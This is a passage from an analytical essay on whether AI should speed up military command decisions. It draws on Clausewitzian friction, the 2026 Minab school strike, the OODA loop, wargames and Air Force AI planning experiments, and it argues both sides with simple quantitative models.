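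If friction persists while the equipment changes so much, it must be appearing in new places. Gardner (2024) argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that new sensors, networks and computing seem to reduce some kinds of friction, but they amplify others and may add new ones. When Watts revised his study in 2004, he could point to Iraq. American forces had performed superbly in the invasion, but more than a year later it was far from clear that the United States would get the stable country it had fought for. Watts considered the difficulty of connecting military means to political ends the most troubling form of friction in America's recent wars.

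Maven's single picture of the battlefield is a smaller example. According to Klare, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources. Commanders in 1940 had too few reports, and this picture supplies plenty, but it may show a radar contact that is seconds old on the same screen as a building label from an earlier decade.

The relocation argument can be pushed too far. If we assume that every improvement only moves friction elsewhere, no evidence can count against the theory. Navies with satellite navigation get lost much less than navies without it, and we have no reason to think it causes them an equal amount of other trouble. Watts claims only that technology will not eliminate friction, so it could still reduce friction a good deal in particular places. In practice, the overload argument depends on whether faster decisions reduce the friction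 that does the damage.

### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Citing the New York Times, Airwars reports that a preliminary US military investigation found that the United States was responsible and that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

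The school building had once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base less than 100 yards away. A wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International reported in Air Force Times. The Washington Post, in an analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had its own website.

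In July, a group of senators wrote to the defense secretary to demand the full investigation (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Their letter summarized press reports that an analyst in the American system had remarked in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

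Commanders had one more chance to catch the error. The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts about old intelligence, but commanders ignored them for "expediency", according to three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026), drawing on the same reporting, reports that the alerts said the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". These details come from unnamed officials, but the basic fault, a targeting record years out of date, is well established.

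A simple sum shows what a faster decision could have contributed:

age of the information at impact = age of the last sound observation + time to decide + time of flight

At Minab the first term was about ten years, or 3,650 days. If staff had taken a day to approve the target and software had reduced that to a minute, the information would have been less than 0.03 percent fresher when the missile arrived. The senators also pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Checking the record needed time, but commanders apparently cut that step.

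By the same arithmetic, speed matters when the target moves. Suppose a drone spotted a missile truck two minutes ago, staff need 20 minutes to decide, and the weapon flies for three. The information is 25 minutes old at impact, and the truck has probably gone. If staff decide in one minute, the information is only six minutes old. Friction therefore leaves speed very valuable against moving targets but almost worthless against a building whose file nobody has opened since 2016.

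Speed can also multiply an error before anyone discovers it. Let r be the number of targets struck per day, e the share of them with a faulty record, and d the number of days before someone finds the fault and corrects it. The number of wrong strikes in that time is

r × e × d

In a hypothetical campaign that strikes 100 targets a day, with a 1 percent fault rate in its target records and five days before the fault is discovered, five strikes go wrong. At 1,000 targets a day with the same fault rate, 50 go wrong. To get back to five, the force would have to discover the fault in half a day or cut the fault rate to 0.1 percent. Nobody has published a fault rate for the Iran campaign. On the time to discovery, a CNN report carried by KEYT suggests that evidence of the mistake at Minab was emerging within the military about a week after the strike, by which time US forces had struck about 3,000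 targets.

The part AI played at Minab, if any, remains unsettled. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.

The strike is a poor example for skeptics who want to show human judgment outperforming machine calculation. If the reporting is right, the software displayed a warning and people overrode it. Semafor also describes computer-vision tools that can compare new satellite images with old ones pixel by pixel. Reviewers could ask for a comparison if something looked odd, but little would have looked odd to someone relying on an outdated file. If a military ran the comparison automatically on every old record, it would be using AI to delay some of its own strikes, and the check might well have spared the school.

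### Cheap prediction, expensive judgment

Friction explains why a decision can go wrong in anyone's hands. Two other arguments hold that machines in particular lack something that command needs.

The first argument is economic. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes prediction easier and so raises the value of the data and judgment that people have to combine with it. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as what the gray shape in a photograph is. Good data and clear judgment may both be scarce in war. In a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay compares their rise in value to the way cheaper bread increases demand for butter and jam.

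Judgment has a narrow meaning in this argument. It is deciding how much each outcome is worth. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. For a strike, let p be the probability that a building is a barracks, B the benefit of destroying a barracks, and C the harm of hitting anything else. Striking is worthwhile only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

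p > C / (B + C)

If a commander considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the probability that a strike is correct must be above 90 percent to justify it. If the ratio is 99 to one, the probability must be above 99 percent. Better prediction improves the estimate of that probability, but it doesn't determine whether the ratio should be nine or 99. Generals, ministers and allies will disagree about the ratio, and they will face many more cases to disagree about as prediction gets easier.

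A government can, however, settle the ratio in advance and have software apply it thousands of times. Rules of engagement already work somewhat like this. Lindsay accepts that full automation may be feasible where people can specify a decision beforehand and have plenty of data for recognizing the situation. His case against automating command depends on the claim that combat rarely meets those conditions.

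To make the case he borrows a list from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who set out eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning. Lindsay goes through them with combat in mind:

1. *Well-defined inputs and outputs.* Hundreds of factors bear on a battle, and they interact.
2. *Large sets of past examples.* Each war has features of its own. Ranges and exercises can supply data for some tactical tasks, but real combat will still bring surprises.
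3. *Clear goals and clear feedback.* War aims are vague, disputed and apt to change, so militaries end up measuring their own activity.
4. *No long chains of reasoning from background knowledge or common sense.* Most command decisions consist of little else.
5. *No need to explain the decision.* Officers must justify themselves to superiors and occasionally to a court martial.
6. *Tolerance for error.* Lindsay grants that war may meet this one more easily, since bombs miss and commanders accept it. Nuclear operations and hostage rescues are exceptions.
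7. *A problem that changes slowly.* Opponents keep adapting to each other.
8. *No dexterity or mobility.* Fighting is physical, equipment breaks, and even staff officers go out to see for themselves what has gone wrong.

The seventh condition is the most awkward for the overload argument, whose advocates expect AI to make war faster. If it does, the enemy's methods will change sooner, and what a system learned from last month's fighting will go out of date sooner too. Lindsay calls this ironic. Promoters of machine-speed war would find the problem hard to deny entirely, although a system that retrains quickly would be less affected.

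He does not conclude that military AI is useless. Automated sensors, loitering munitions and armed drones are in service, and he expects less glamorous uses in logistics, administration and intelligence. AI works, in his view, where an organization has already turned a messy problem into a stable one. (He takes encouragement from David Parnas, a computer scientist who made similar objections to missile-defense software in the 1980s.)

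### Abduction

In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the more sweeping claim that command decisions need abduction (inferring the best explanation from sparse evidence), whereas machine learning relies on induction (generalizing from many cases).

Suppose an enemy has shelled a sector before each of its last twelve attacks. Expecting an attack when the shelling starts again is induction. Now suppose the enemy's radios go silent one night for the first time. The enemy may be about to attack, withdrawing, or short of batteries. With no past cases to count, an officer who recalls that bridging equipment moved up on Tuesday and decides that an attack is coming has reasoned by abduction.

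Hunter and Bowen hold that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other, so more data and computing power will not give machines a useful role in tactical or strategic command. If they are right, militaries will never be able to usefully automate command, however overloaded their staffs become. But a single counterexample would refute a claim this absolute.

Training a machine-learning system by induction also does not mean that the system can only perform induction. Natural selection produced the human brain by blind trial and error, yet people can think in other ways.

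### Both arguments against the AI of late 2026

All of this work dates from 2022 and 2023 and is about narrow machine learning. Lindsay's article says that the forms of AI then getting so much attention were all automated prediction, and that artificial general intelligence was "still just science fiction". As of late 2026, AI agents complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved long-standing mathematical conjectures.

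Much of that software work is abduction by any ordinary standard, because the agent infers the best explanation from sparse evidence. When a program that used to run crashes, the agent reads the error message, guesses at a cause and tests the guess. If the guess is wrong, it tries other explanations, sometimes for hours. Hunter and Bowen could reply that the agent is really matching patterns from the code it was trained on. But if pattern-matching finds the fault in a program that nobody had seen before, a general can no longer use that distinction to judge what the machine can do, and the abduction argument has failed in its categorical form.

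Several of Lindsay's conditions have weakened as well. AI is now good at long chains of reasoning from broad knowledge, the fourth condition. The second condition now matters less because a general model can attempt a task from written instructions, without thousands of labeled examples. Agents can also write out reasons for their recommendations, which helps with the fifth condition, though those reasons may not be what produced the recommendations.

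Results in software and mathematics can be checked easily and reliably, which is rarely possible in war. An agent can run a program a thousand times, and a proof can be verified, but a general cannot rerun an attack with the reserve on the other flank. The evidence from 2026 therefore shows that machines can produce good explanations, but it is much weaker evidence of how they perform when they must act before anyone can find out whether an explanation is true. The uneven performance that Nichols described, which is a nuisance in programming, could be catastrophic in a military campaign.

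Four of the skeptics' premises do not depend on how clever the machine is.

Missing data is the most basic. Information theory has a result called the data-processing inequality. Let X be the state of the world, Y a record of it, and Z anything that software computes from the record alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the amount of information that Y carries about X. In words, no amount of processing can get more about a building out of a file than the file contains. A better model comes closer to the limit but cannot pass it.

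However, an agent can fetch another file. At Minab, the targeting process did not check Google Earth or the school's own website, where the facts were available. AI is good at searching many places, and an agent with permission to search would presumably have found those facts in minutes. But an agent can't look up the enemy commander's plan for next week if it exists only in the commander's head.

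Deception limits what even a perfect reasoner can do. Suppose an enemy hides ten real missile launchers among 40 decoys that look the same to every available sensor. The chance that any given object is real is 20 percent, whether an officer works it out in an hour or a program does so in a millisecond. Striking all 50 wastes 40 missiles, and deciding faster doesn't reduce that waste. Better sensors may distinguish the decoys from the launchers, but only until the enemy builds better decoys. Clark, Patt and Walton also worry that feints could teach an algorithm bad lessons.

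Progress in AI does not resolve disputes about aims. When President Trump reportedly called off an attack on Iran in July because interceptors were in short supply, he was weighing damage to Iran against danger to American bases and Gulf cities. An AI system could have estimated both more accurately than his staff did. It could even have produced an argument for one course. But how much danger to accept on other people's behalf depends on whose preferences count, and a more accurate estimate does not settle that.

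Finally, automating target approval would make it harder, though not impossible, to investigate who was responsible for a bad strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure in the legal duty to take all feasible precautions. If commanders bypassed the warnings, investigators can ask them why. If software had approved the target list, investigators would have to question whoever authorized the software and set its thresholds, possibly years earlier and in several different offices. But human accountability has not worked impressively in this case. The investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April, and the senators were still asking to see them in July.

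Missing data and deception would trouble a human commander as much as an automated system, so they are reasons to distrust fast decisions in general. Only disputed aims and responsibility are reasons to want a person to make the decision.

### Compared with whom?

Friction impairs human commanders too, which is the obvious objection to the skeptics' argument. In December 1944 the German army assembled a major offensive in the Ardennes, partly under radio silence, and Allied intelligence largely missed it. Allied staffs had seen signs of an attack but interpreted them in light of their belief that Germany was too weak to launch one, a common human error in abduction (inferring the best explanation). Officers at such headquarters have to deal with stale records and decoys while frightened and short of sleep. Skeptics therefore have to show that friction would degrade a machine's decisions more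 than it degrades those of tired officers.

Watts's theory also supports this. His working hypothesis is that a technological advantage widens its owner's options, narrows the opponent's, or does both, so its value depends on the difference between the two sides. RealClearWorld's *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023) describes how John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned theorist, complained in the margins of his copy of *On War* that Clausewitz wanted to overcome his own friction but gave no thought to increasing the enemy's. By this standard, a mediocre system can be worth having. For example, software that misjudges one situation in ten gives its side an advantage over an enemy whose staff misjudges one in five.

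Average error rates don't show how the errors are distributed. If 100 headquarters have separate staffs, each with a 2 percent chance of falling for a certain deception, on average two will be fooled. If they judge independently, there is practically no chance that all of them will be. If all 100 instead use the same software, with a 2 percent chance that it contains a flaw that makes it fall for the deception, the average is still two, but there is a 98 percent chance that no headquarters is fooled and a 2 percent chance that all of them are fooled at once. An enemy who discovers the flaw can also choose when to exploit it. Human staffs share blind spots too, because they went to the same schools and read the same manuals, so the difference is one of degree.

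Automated command should be compared with a human staff that uses the same software, since any modern headquarters will have it. With a person still approving each target, the software can check old records around the clock, compare satellite images and suggest explanations that a tired officer would miss. Removing that person saves the time approval takes and prevents some bad overrides, perhaps including the one at Minab. It also prevents good overrides, and nobody has published a count of either kind.

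## Does deciding faster win wars? The OODA loop and its critics

Removing a person from target approval saves time, so the case for doing it depends on how much that time matters in war. Many American officers would say that speed decides wars. They learned this through the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, taught either as John Boyd conceived it or in a simplified form.

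### Boyd's loop

Boyd flew the F-86 Sabre in the Korean War and later taught fighter tactics at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. He wanted to explain why American pilots had so often beaten the Soviet-built MiG-15, which could climb faster and fly higher. His answer was that a Sabre pilot saw more through the bubble canopy and, thanks to hydraulic controls, could switch from one maneuver to the next sooner. After a few switches, the MiG pilot was still countering a turn that the Sabre had already left. (The Americans were also better trained than most of their opponents, which is a rival explanation.)

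Boyd spent the following decades extending the idea from dogfights to war in general. An artillery officer, for example, might begin the loop by observing a column of trucks at dusk. The officer orients by working out what the trucks are for. The enemy usually resupplies at this hour, so the trucks are probably carrying supplies. The officer decides to shell the road, acts by giving the order, and then observes what happens.

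Most officers learn the loop as a circle of four steps. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, calls this the "simple" loop and contrasts it with the "real" one, which Boyd presented in his last briefing in 1995. In the later version, a person's orientation, which consists of their culture, experience and habits of analysis, affects every other step, including what they notice. Feedback can correct the next action, as when the officer adjusts the guns because the first shells fell short. It can also correct the orientation, as when the trucks keep coming despite heavy fire and the officer realizes they may not be carrying supplies.

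The theory of victory that people usually draw from Boyd needs only the simple loop. Suppose an enemy takes E hours to get from observing to acting, and your force changes the situation every T hours. If

T < E

then every enemy action responds to a situation that has already passed. With T at two hours and E at three, an enemy who observes your 6:00 move acts on it at 9:00, but you moved again at 8:00. White (2026), the deputy director of a center at the U.S. Army War College, describes Boyd's logic as "out cycling the adversary", so that dilemmas arrive faster than the other side can process them.

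The inequality only helps if the enemy has to answer each move, and a defender behind deep minefields can ignore many feints. A staff also has to learn from its own actions. If it decides every T hours and results take F hours to come back, it makes about F/T decisions before it finds out how the first one went. That is three decisions when F is six hours and T is two, and 60 if software cuts T to six minutes while F stays the same.

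### Objections to the speed theory

Boyd's admirers complain that enthusiasts for speed adopted his loop but ignored its orientation step. Johnson, whose article is largely an argument of this kind, thinks that people who focus unduly on speed treat the loop as a race, when Boyd was interested in how people adapt to surprises. If a commander misunderstands the situation, deciding faster only brings the mistake sooner, as happened at Minab.

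Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer who wrote a long study of Boyd's thought, has defended him on similar grounds. In Johnson's account, Osinga's side holds that critics of the loop attack a caricature. That may be true, but this defense makes the loop less useful as evidence. Johnson accepts that the full version is a helpful analogy, not a rigorously tested model, and that it struggles to meet the usual standards for a falsifiable theory. It therefore cannot establish that a military will lose unless it automates its headquarters.

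Jim Storr, a former British Army officer, doubts that the loop describes how a headquarters works. In a dogfight, one person performs all four steps and sees the result within seconds. A division has thousands of people, who keep watching while the last order takes effect. If planning took 12 hours and carrying out the plan took 24, a literal loop would last 36 hours, and the division could not respond to anything sooner. Real divisions respond much sooner because they observe and act all the time and decide when they need to. So there may be no single cycle for a faster enemy to get inside.

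Boyd said that the faster rhythm of an organization's lower levels "must work within the larger and slower rhythm of the higher levels", or the whole system loses its cohesion. For example, if a brigade assigns fuel and artillery every six hours and one of its battalions changes direction every hour, the battalion will spend most of the day away from its support. Speeding up one level can therefore slow the whole force.

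The history behind the theory is also disputed. Boyd relied heavily on German victories such as the defeat of France in 1940, in which French orders kept arriving after events had made them obsolete. The Australian historian Stephen Robinson argues that Boyd trusted German generals' self-serving accounts of their own brilliance. Even if Robinson is right, the French orders were late, but how much that contributed to the defeat remains an open question.

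White worries about what automation does to the feedback. He thinks militaries are replacing the loop with what he calls "predict-act", in which software forecasts the enemy's next move and triggers a response once its confidence passes a threshold a person set beforehand. His examples of systems already in service include the Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome. He fears that two such systems could react to each other, as trading algorithms did on May 6, 2010, when they wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.

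His own example shows that automation can keep some of the feedback. Phalanx tracks its outgoing rounds by radar and corrects its aim as it fires, in a very fast loop. But the gun has no way to recheck whether its target is a missile, so it lacks feedback that would correct the orientation step. Software would need that feedback to decide whether a radar contact means that a war has started.

### The value of waiting

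Acting early also uses up the chance to learn more. Let a be the probability that acting now succeeds, b the probability that acting later succeeds, and q the probability that the opportunity is still there later. If a failed attempt costs nothing, waiting pays when

q × b > a, or q > a/b

Suppose a commander can attack now with a 60 percent chance of having picked the right target, or wait for another report and attack with an 85 percent chance. Waiting is better if the opportunity has more than about a 71 percent chance (0.60/0.85) of lasting until the report arrives. Otherwise, the commander should attack now.

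Failed attempts usually do some harm, which favors waiting. If hitting the wrong target does as much harm as hitting the right one does good, acting now is worth 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and acting later is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. Waiting is then better if q is above 0.20/0.70, or only about 0.29.

How long to wait depends on how quickly opportunities of that kind disappear. If half of them are gone after a time h, and the rest keep disappearing at the same rate, the share left after a delay t is 2^(−t/h). When failure is free, waiting pays as long as

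t < h × log₂(b/a)

For 60 and 85 percent, the logarithm is almost exactly one half, so the commander can wait up to half of h for the better report. That is ten minutes for a missile truck with an h of 20 minutes, and several weeks for a bunker that will probably stay in place for months.

The model leaves out how the enemy uses the delay. If the enemy is about to attack, he can do far worse than slip away, and q understates the harm of waiting. Advocates of speed tend to have such cases in mind, with some justification.

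### The mosaic wargames

The overload argument has its own experimental evidence from three wargames, set around 2035, that Clark and colleagues ran to test mosaic warfare. In the hardest game, American forces had to break up a network of enemy radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. A "Traditional" team used today's planning methods and a projected version of today's force. A "Mosaic" team had a force of roughly equal capability, divided into many small units, and a program that proposed three courses of action each turn.

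The Mosaic team planned faster and more consistently because its players treated the program's proposals as "85 percent solutions" that they only had to adjust. The Traditional team spent so long on its fifth turn of the last game that it had no time to plan a sixth. Only the Mosaic team achieved its objectives. It lost more units, but they were cheap, and together they cost less than a third as much as the units the Traditional team lost.

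The designers' own account, OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019), describes the program as "not a true AI, but rather a heuristic", a set of simple rules that scored each unit against the commander's stated preferences and always returned some workable answer. The games therefore provide no evidence of how well an AI would plan a battle. But if a crude aid can take over so much of the work of matching units to tasks, that work may be easier to automate than either side assumes.

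The games could not show that speed wins, because the designers had built that assumption into the scoring. As OR/MS Today explains, they penalized each team for the time it took to choose, and the penalty could cut a force's effectiveness by as much as 40 percent. In a few cases it caused a larger and better force to lose. They measured effectiveness with Lanchester's equations, a standard model of combat. In the best-known version, a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. On that version, a 40 percent penalty would let 78 units beat 100 of the same quality:

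78² = 6,084, and 0.6 × 100² = 6,000

It is reasonable to penalize slowness in a game about tempo, the rate at which a force carries out effective actions. But because the penalty is built into the game, the result cannot count as evidence that slowness is a disadvantage in war.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. The enemy followed a script, so they could not test whether speed and complexity would confuse an opponent, as the concept intends. They assumed that engineers had solved the problems of supply, communications, machine control and autonomy. The Mosaic team also had more people, though it had more to coordinate. One detail of the third game helps the skeptics. Returning players on the Traditional team left more of the tactics to their subordinates and narrowed the gap in actions per turn, until losses forced them back into detailed planning.

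### Speed in Iraq, 2003

Advocates of speed used to cite the invasion of Iraq more than any other case. The US-led coalition brought down Saddam Hussein's regime in less than three weeks, as RAND (2007) notes, and with few casualties. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and many others credited speed, precision and good information.

Stephen Biddle, an American defense scholar, checked this against 176 interviews with participants on both sides. He concluded that Iraqi weakness may have been necessary for such an easy victory. Much of the Iraqi army had given up before there was any fast advance to react to, so the attackers did not need to decide faster to defeat those troops. One battalion commander in the 11th Division briefed his officers on how to surrender before even the air war began, and only 150 of his 520 soldiers were left when he did so.

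Speed may even have backfired once. On March 23 a US Army maintenance company took a wrong turn and drove into an ambush at Nasiriyah. The pace of the advance may have contributed to the error, since moving fast tires drivers and leaves less time to plan. Several Marine officers who later fought in the city believed that the ambush looked like an Iraqi victory and persuaded Iraqi soldiers to stay and fight when they had meant to desert.

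Iraq did react to the American advance, and this is the finding hardest to reconcile with the speed theory. After the war had started, it moved parts of four Republican Guard divisions into the path of the advance. Observers in civilian clothes counted vehicles, and couriers carried their reports. The movement was incomplete and badly coordinated, and American speed may be part of the reason. But if T < E were enough to paralyze an army, it would have paralyzed this one. Iraqi commanders knew that the Americans were heading for Baghdad and could identify the roads leading there without a fast decision cycle.

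Biddle's evidence concerns the pace of a whole force, and deciding is only one part of that. A single war against a weak army also cannot settle whether deciding faster wins wars. But his evidence does remove the best recent example of speed winning by itself.

### AI tools against human crews

The US Air Force has run the most direct comparisons of planning speed. In its DASH experiments, software companies get about two weeks to build AI tools for one narrow step of battle management, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of human crews.

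| Experiment | Human crews | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, summer 2025 | Baseline | About seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, 97% of plans workable (best tool) |
| MASH, May 2026 | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in the same time (one captain's account) |

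Reports on DASH-2 differ on whether the AI traded quality for speed. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quoted Maj. Gen. Robert Claude as telling reporters that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that does not suit the weather. Human plans also contain mistakes. Henley's Air Force article, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, put the software's accuracy on a par with the crews' and described a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 percent.

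The volume of output was also a problem. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, 90 of those 300 would be invalid. A person would need 100 hours to review 6,000 solutions at one minute each. A commander needs only a few good options, so the useful skill is ranking the solutions.

DASH-3 is much harder for skeptics to explain away. According to the figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool beat the crews on both speed and quality. John Ohlund, the colonel in charge, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under stress. One participant was an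 enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material. The crews forgot some of it, while the company behind the winning tool had cleaned and reformatted all of it for its software beforehand.

These caveats explain why the humans did badly, but wars also present tired people with unfamiliar problems. The data cleaning is a more serious limitation, because wartime data will not arrive in tidy spreadsheets. Generating plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model, so by the bottleneck arithmetic, a huge gain on that step may be a small one overall. The obvious answer is to automate more steps, and the Air Force has begun to do so with MASH, which chained together three tools from different companies. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* gives the captain's account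 of it. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way.

"Workable" in these experiments means that evaluators judged a plan valid. Nobody carried it out against an opponent who was trying to wreck it. The Air Force seems to be moving toward testing plans against an opponent. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley said that a more recent DASH sprint drew on game theory and set problems with no perfect answer. Ohlund said in the same article that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". The article gives no scores for the sprint.

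### Staffs that trust the machine

The Army's evidence is less favorable to AI and much more limited. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the Army War College in July 2025. In one, as soon as the rules allowed, a team playing a Pacific scenario asked Donovan, a military chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan ignored limits on resources. The players noticed about 30 minutes in, but one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

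In the other exercise, students worked out a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor the chatbot mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that such models cannot reason beyond their data, but the proof is weak because the students missed Taiwan too, and the person who spotted the gap was an experienced facilitator. GPT-4o was also more than a year old at the time, and current models are far stronger. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal.

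The anchoring in the Pacific game is different because it concerns how people behave. The designers of the mosaic wargames saw it too. They had planned for players rejecting the program and were surprised by how readily everyone accepted it. Some players credited it with abilities that its designers knew it lacked. Clark and colleagues counted this acceptance as a success because they wanted to know whether commanders would trust a machine's plans, while Wilcox and Metcalf counted much the same behavior as a failure.

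Better software will not necessarily fix this. Users learn to check a tool that is right 70 percent of the time, but if it is right 97 percent of the time, they may stop checking well before they see it fail. Johnson cites research in which people deferred to machines more as stress rose and time ran short, which are the conditions in which a military would most want the tool.

### If AI is both faster and better

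DASH-3 suggests that speed need not reduce quality, although many objections to speed assume that it does. Skeptics should therefore give up the claim that a fast plan is bound to be careless. The tools in DASH-3 took only two weeks to build in 2025, so skeptics should also expect the next ones to be better.

This weakens the case for waiting but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example, the later attack was 25 points more likely to be right. Suppose 15 of those points come from analyzing reports that the staff already has, and ten from a drone that will pass over the target in an hour. Good software can supply the 15 points immediately, but it can't make the drone arrive sooner. Attacking now then succeeds 75 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent after the drone's pass, so waiting is better only if the probability that the opportunity survives is above 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88.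 Better AI therefore makes waiting worthwhile less often, which partly supports the advocates of speed.

Faster planning also lets a commander wait for more information, so one with very fast software may well decide later than one without it. If an attack has to start at noon and the plan takes 19 minutes to write, the staff must begin by 11:41 with whatever it knows then. With a tool that writes the plan in one minute, the staff can keep collecting reports until 11:59.

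None of this requires the software to make the final decision. Human approval takes time, so the same formula can estimate the effect of that delay. Suppose the software picks the right target 85 percent of the time and a person needs two minutes to check its choice. Against the missile truck with an h of 20 minutes, the delay loses about 7 percent of the opportunities. If failure does no harm, the check is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy above 91 percent, which a hurried officer might not manage. Against a target with an h of one day, the same delay loses about a tenth of 1 percent of the opportunities, and the check is worthwhile if it improves accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

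## How hierarchy, doctrine and standard procedures reduce the coordination load

An officer can spend two minutes checking each of a machine's choices if there are ten a day, but not if there are a thousand. The number of decisions that reach any one person depends largely on how the force is organized, and armies were reducing it long before they had computers. Critics who think organizations can handle the coordination load are relying on that experience.

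### Pairs and reporting links

A force of n units contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and any two units can in principle get in each other's way, by crowding the same road or firing into the same wood. A force of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and a force of 200 has 19,900, about four times as many.

In a hierarchy with a span of control of five, 20 commanders lead the 100 units, four lead those 20, and one leads the four. That makes 25 commanders and 124 reporting links, and nobody deals with more than five subordinates and one superior. With 200 units, there are 51 commanders and 250 links, so the number of links roughly doubles while the number of pairs of units quadruples.

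This comparison overstates how much hierarchy reduces coordination, because units still have the same reasons to deal with each other after they are organized into groups. Only 200 of the 4,950 pairs belong to the same group of five. When units from different groups get in each other's way, the problem has to go up to a commander they share, and for 3,750 of the pairs that is the top commander.

This hierarchy works only if distant pairs rarely need the top commander's help. Suppose each pair inside a group has one problem an hour for the group's leader to resolve. The leader then handles ten problems an hour, which is busy but possible. If each of the 3,750 distant pairs needs help once every 1,000 hours, the top commander gets fewer than four problems an hour. If each needs help once every ten hours, the top commander gets 375 an hour, or about one every ten seconds, which is too many to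 handle.

### Why most units can ignore each other

The favorable case is a system that Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts interact strongly within subsystems and only weakly between them. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. The cubicles in a room reach about the same temperature within a few hours, but the whole building takes several days to even out. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run only the average temperature of the other rooms affects it. Simon thought departmental boundaries in an organization worked much like the walls.

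Similarly, a battalion commander needs to know whether the neighboring battalion will hold the ridge until noon, but has little need to know where it has parked its trucks.

Simon's example of a safe also applies to the trillions of combinations in the overload argument. A safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, takes about fifty billion billion tries to open by blind search. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about 500. Similarly, twenty units and five tasks allow 95 trillion assignments, but a staff that could judge each unit's task separately would have to consider only 100 pairings of unit and task. Real staffs are somewhere in between, since two squadrons may need the same tanker.

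Dividing the work also limits the damage when something goes wrong. Simon imagined two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. The first must start again after every interruption, while the second builds stable pieces of ten parts and loses only the piece he is working on. Simon calculated that with a 1 percent chance of interruption at each part, the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. A plan in which every unit's task depends on every other unit's is vulnerable in the same way as the first man's watch, and an enemy will cause worse disruptions than a telephone call. Software could rebuild such a plan quickly, but the units would still have to receive the new version and act on it.

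None of this proves that a given force is nearly decomposable. Simon said that such systems, though common in nature and society, are a tiny fraction of the ones we can imagine. He also noted that telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over long distances, which makes proximity matter less. Military data links do the same and could weaken the separation that makes a hierarchy work.

In *Organization Design* (1974), the management scholar Jay Galbraith took up Simon's ideas about the limits of human attention. He treated an organization as a processor of information and argued that the more uncertain its task, the more information people must exchange while doing it. Rules cover routine cases, and managers handle the exceptions. When exceptions overwhelm the managers, the organization has four remedies. It can build in slack, such as an extra hour between two attacks. It can make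 units self-contained, for example by giving a brigade its own artillery so it doesn't have to request any. It can buy better information systems. Or it can let people in different units settle matters directly, as liaison officers do.

Galbraith's list of four options is a useful corrective to the overload argument, which goes almost directly from too many exceptions to better information systems. Each option has drawbacks. Slack wastes time, for example, and a brigade with its own guns may leave them idle while another brigade badly needs them. An organization that chooses none of the four gets slack anyway, in the form of worse performance.

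### Decisions settled before the battle

Armies have turned these ideas into everyday devices, each of which spares someone a decision during the fighting.

| Device | What it settles in advance | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unit boundary | Which headquarters is responsible for a piece of ground | What to do there |
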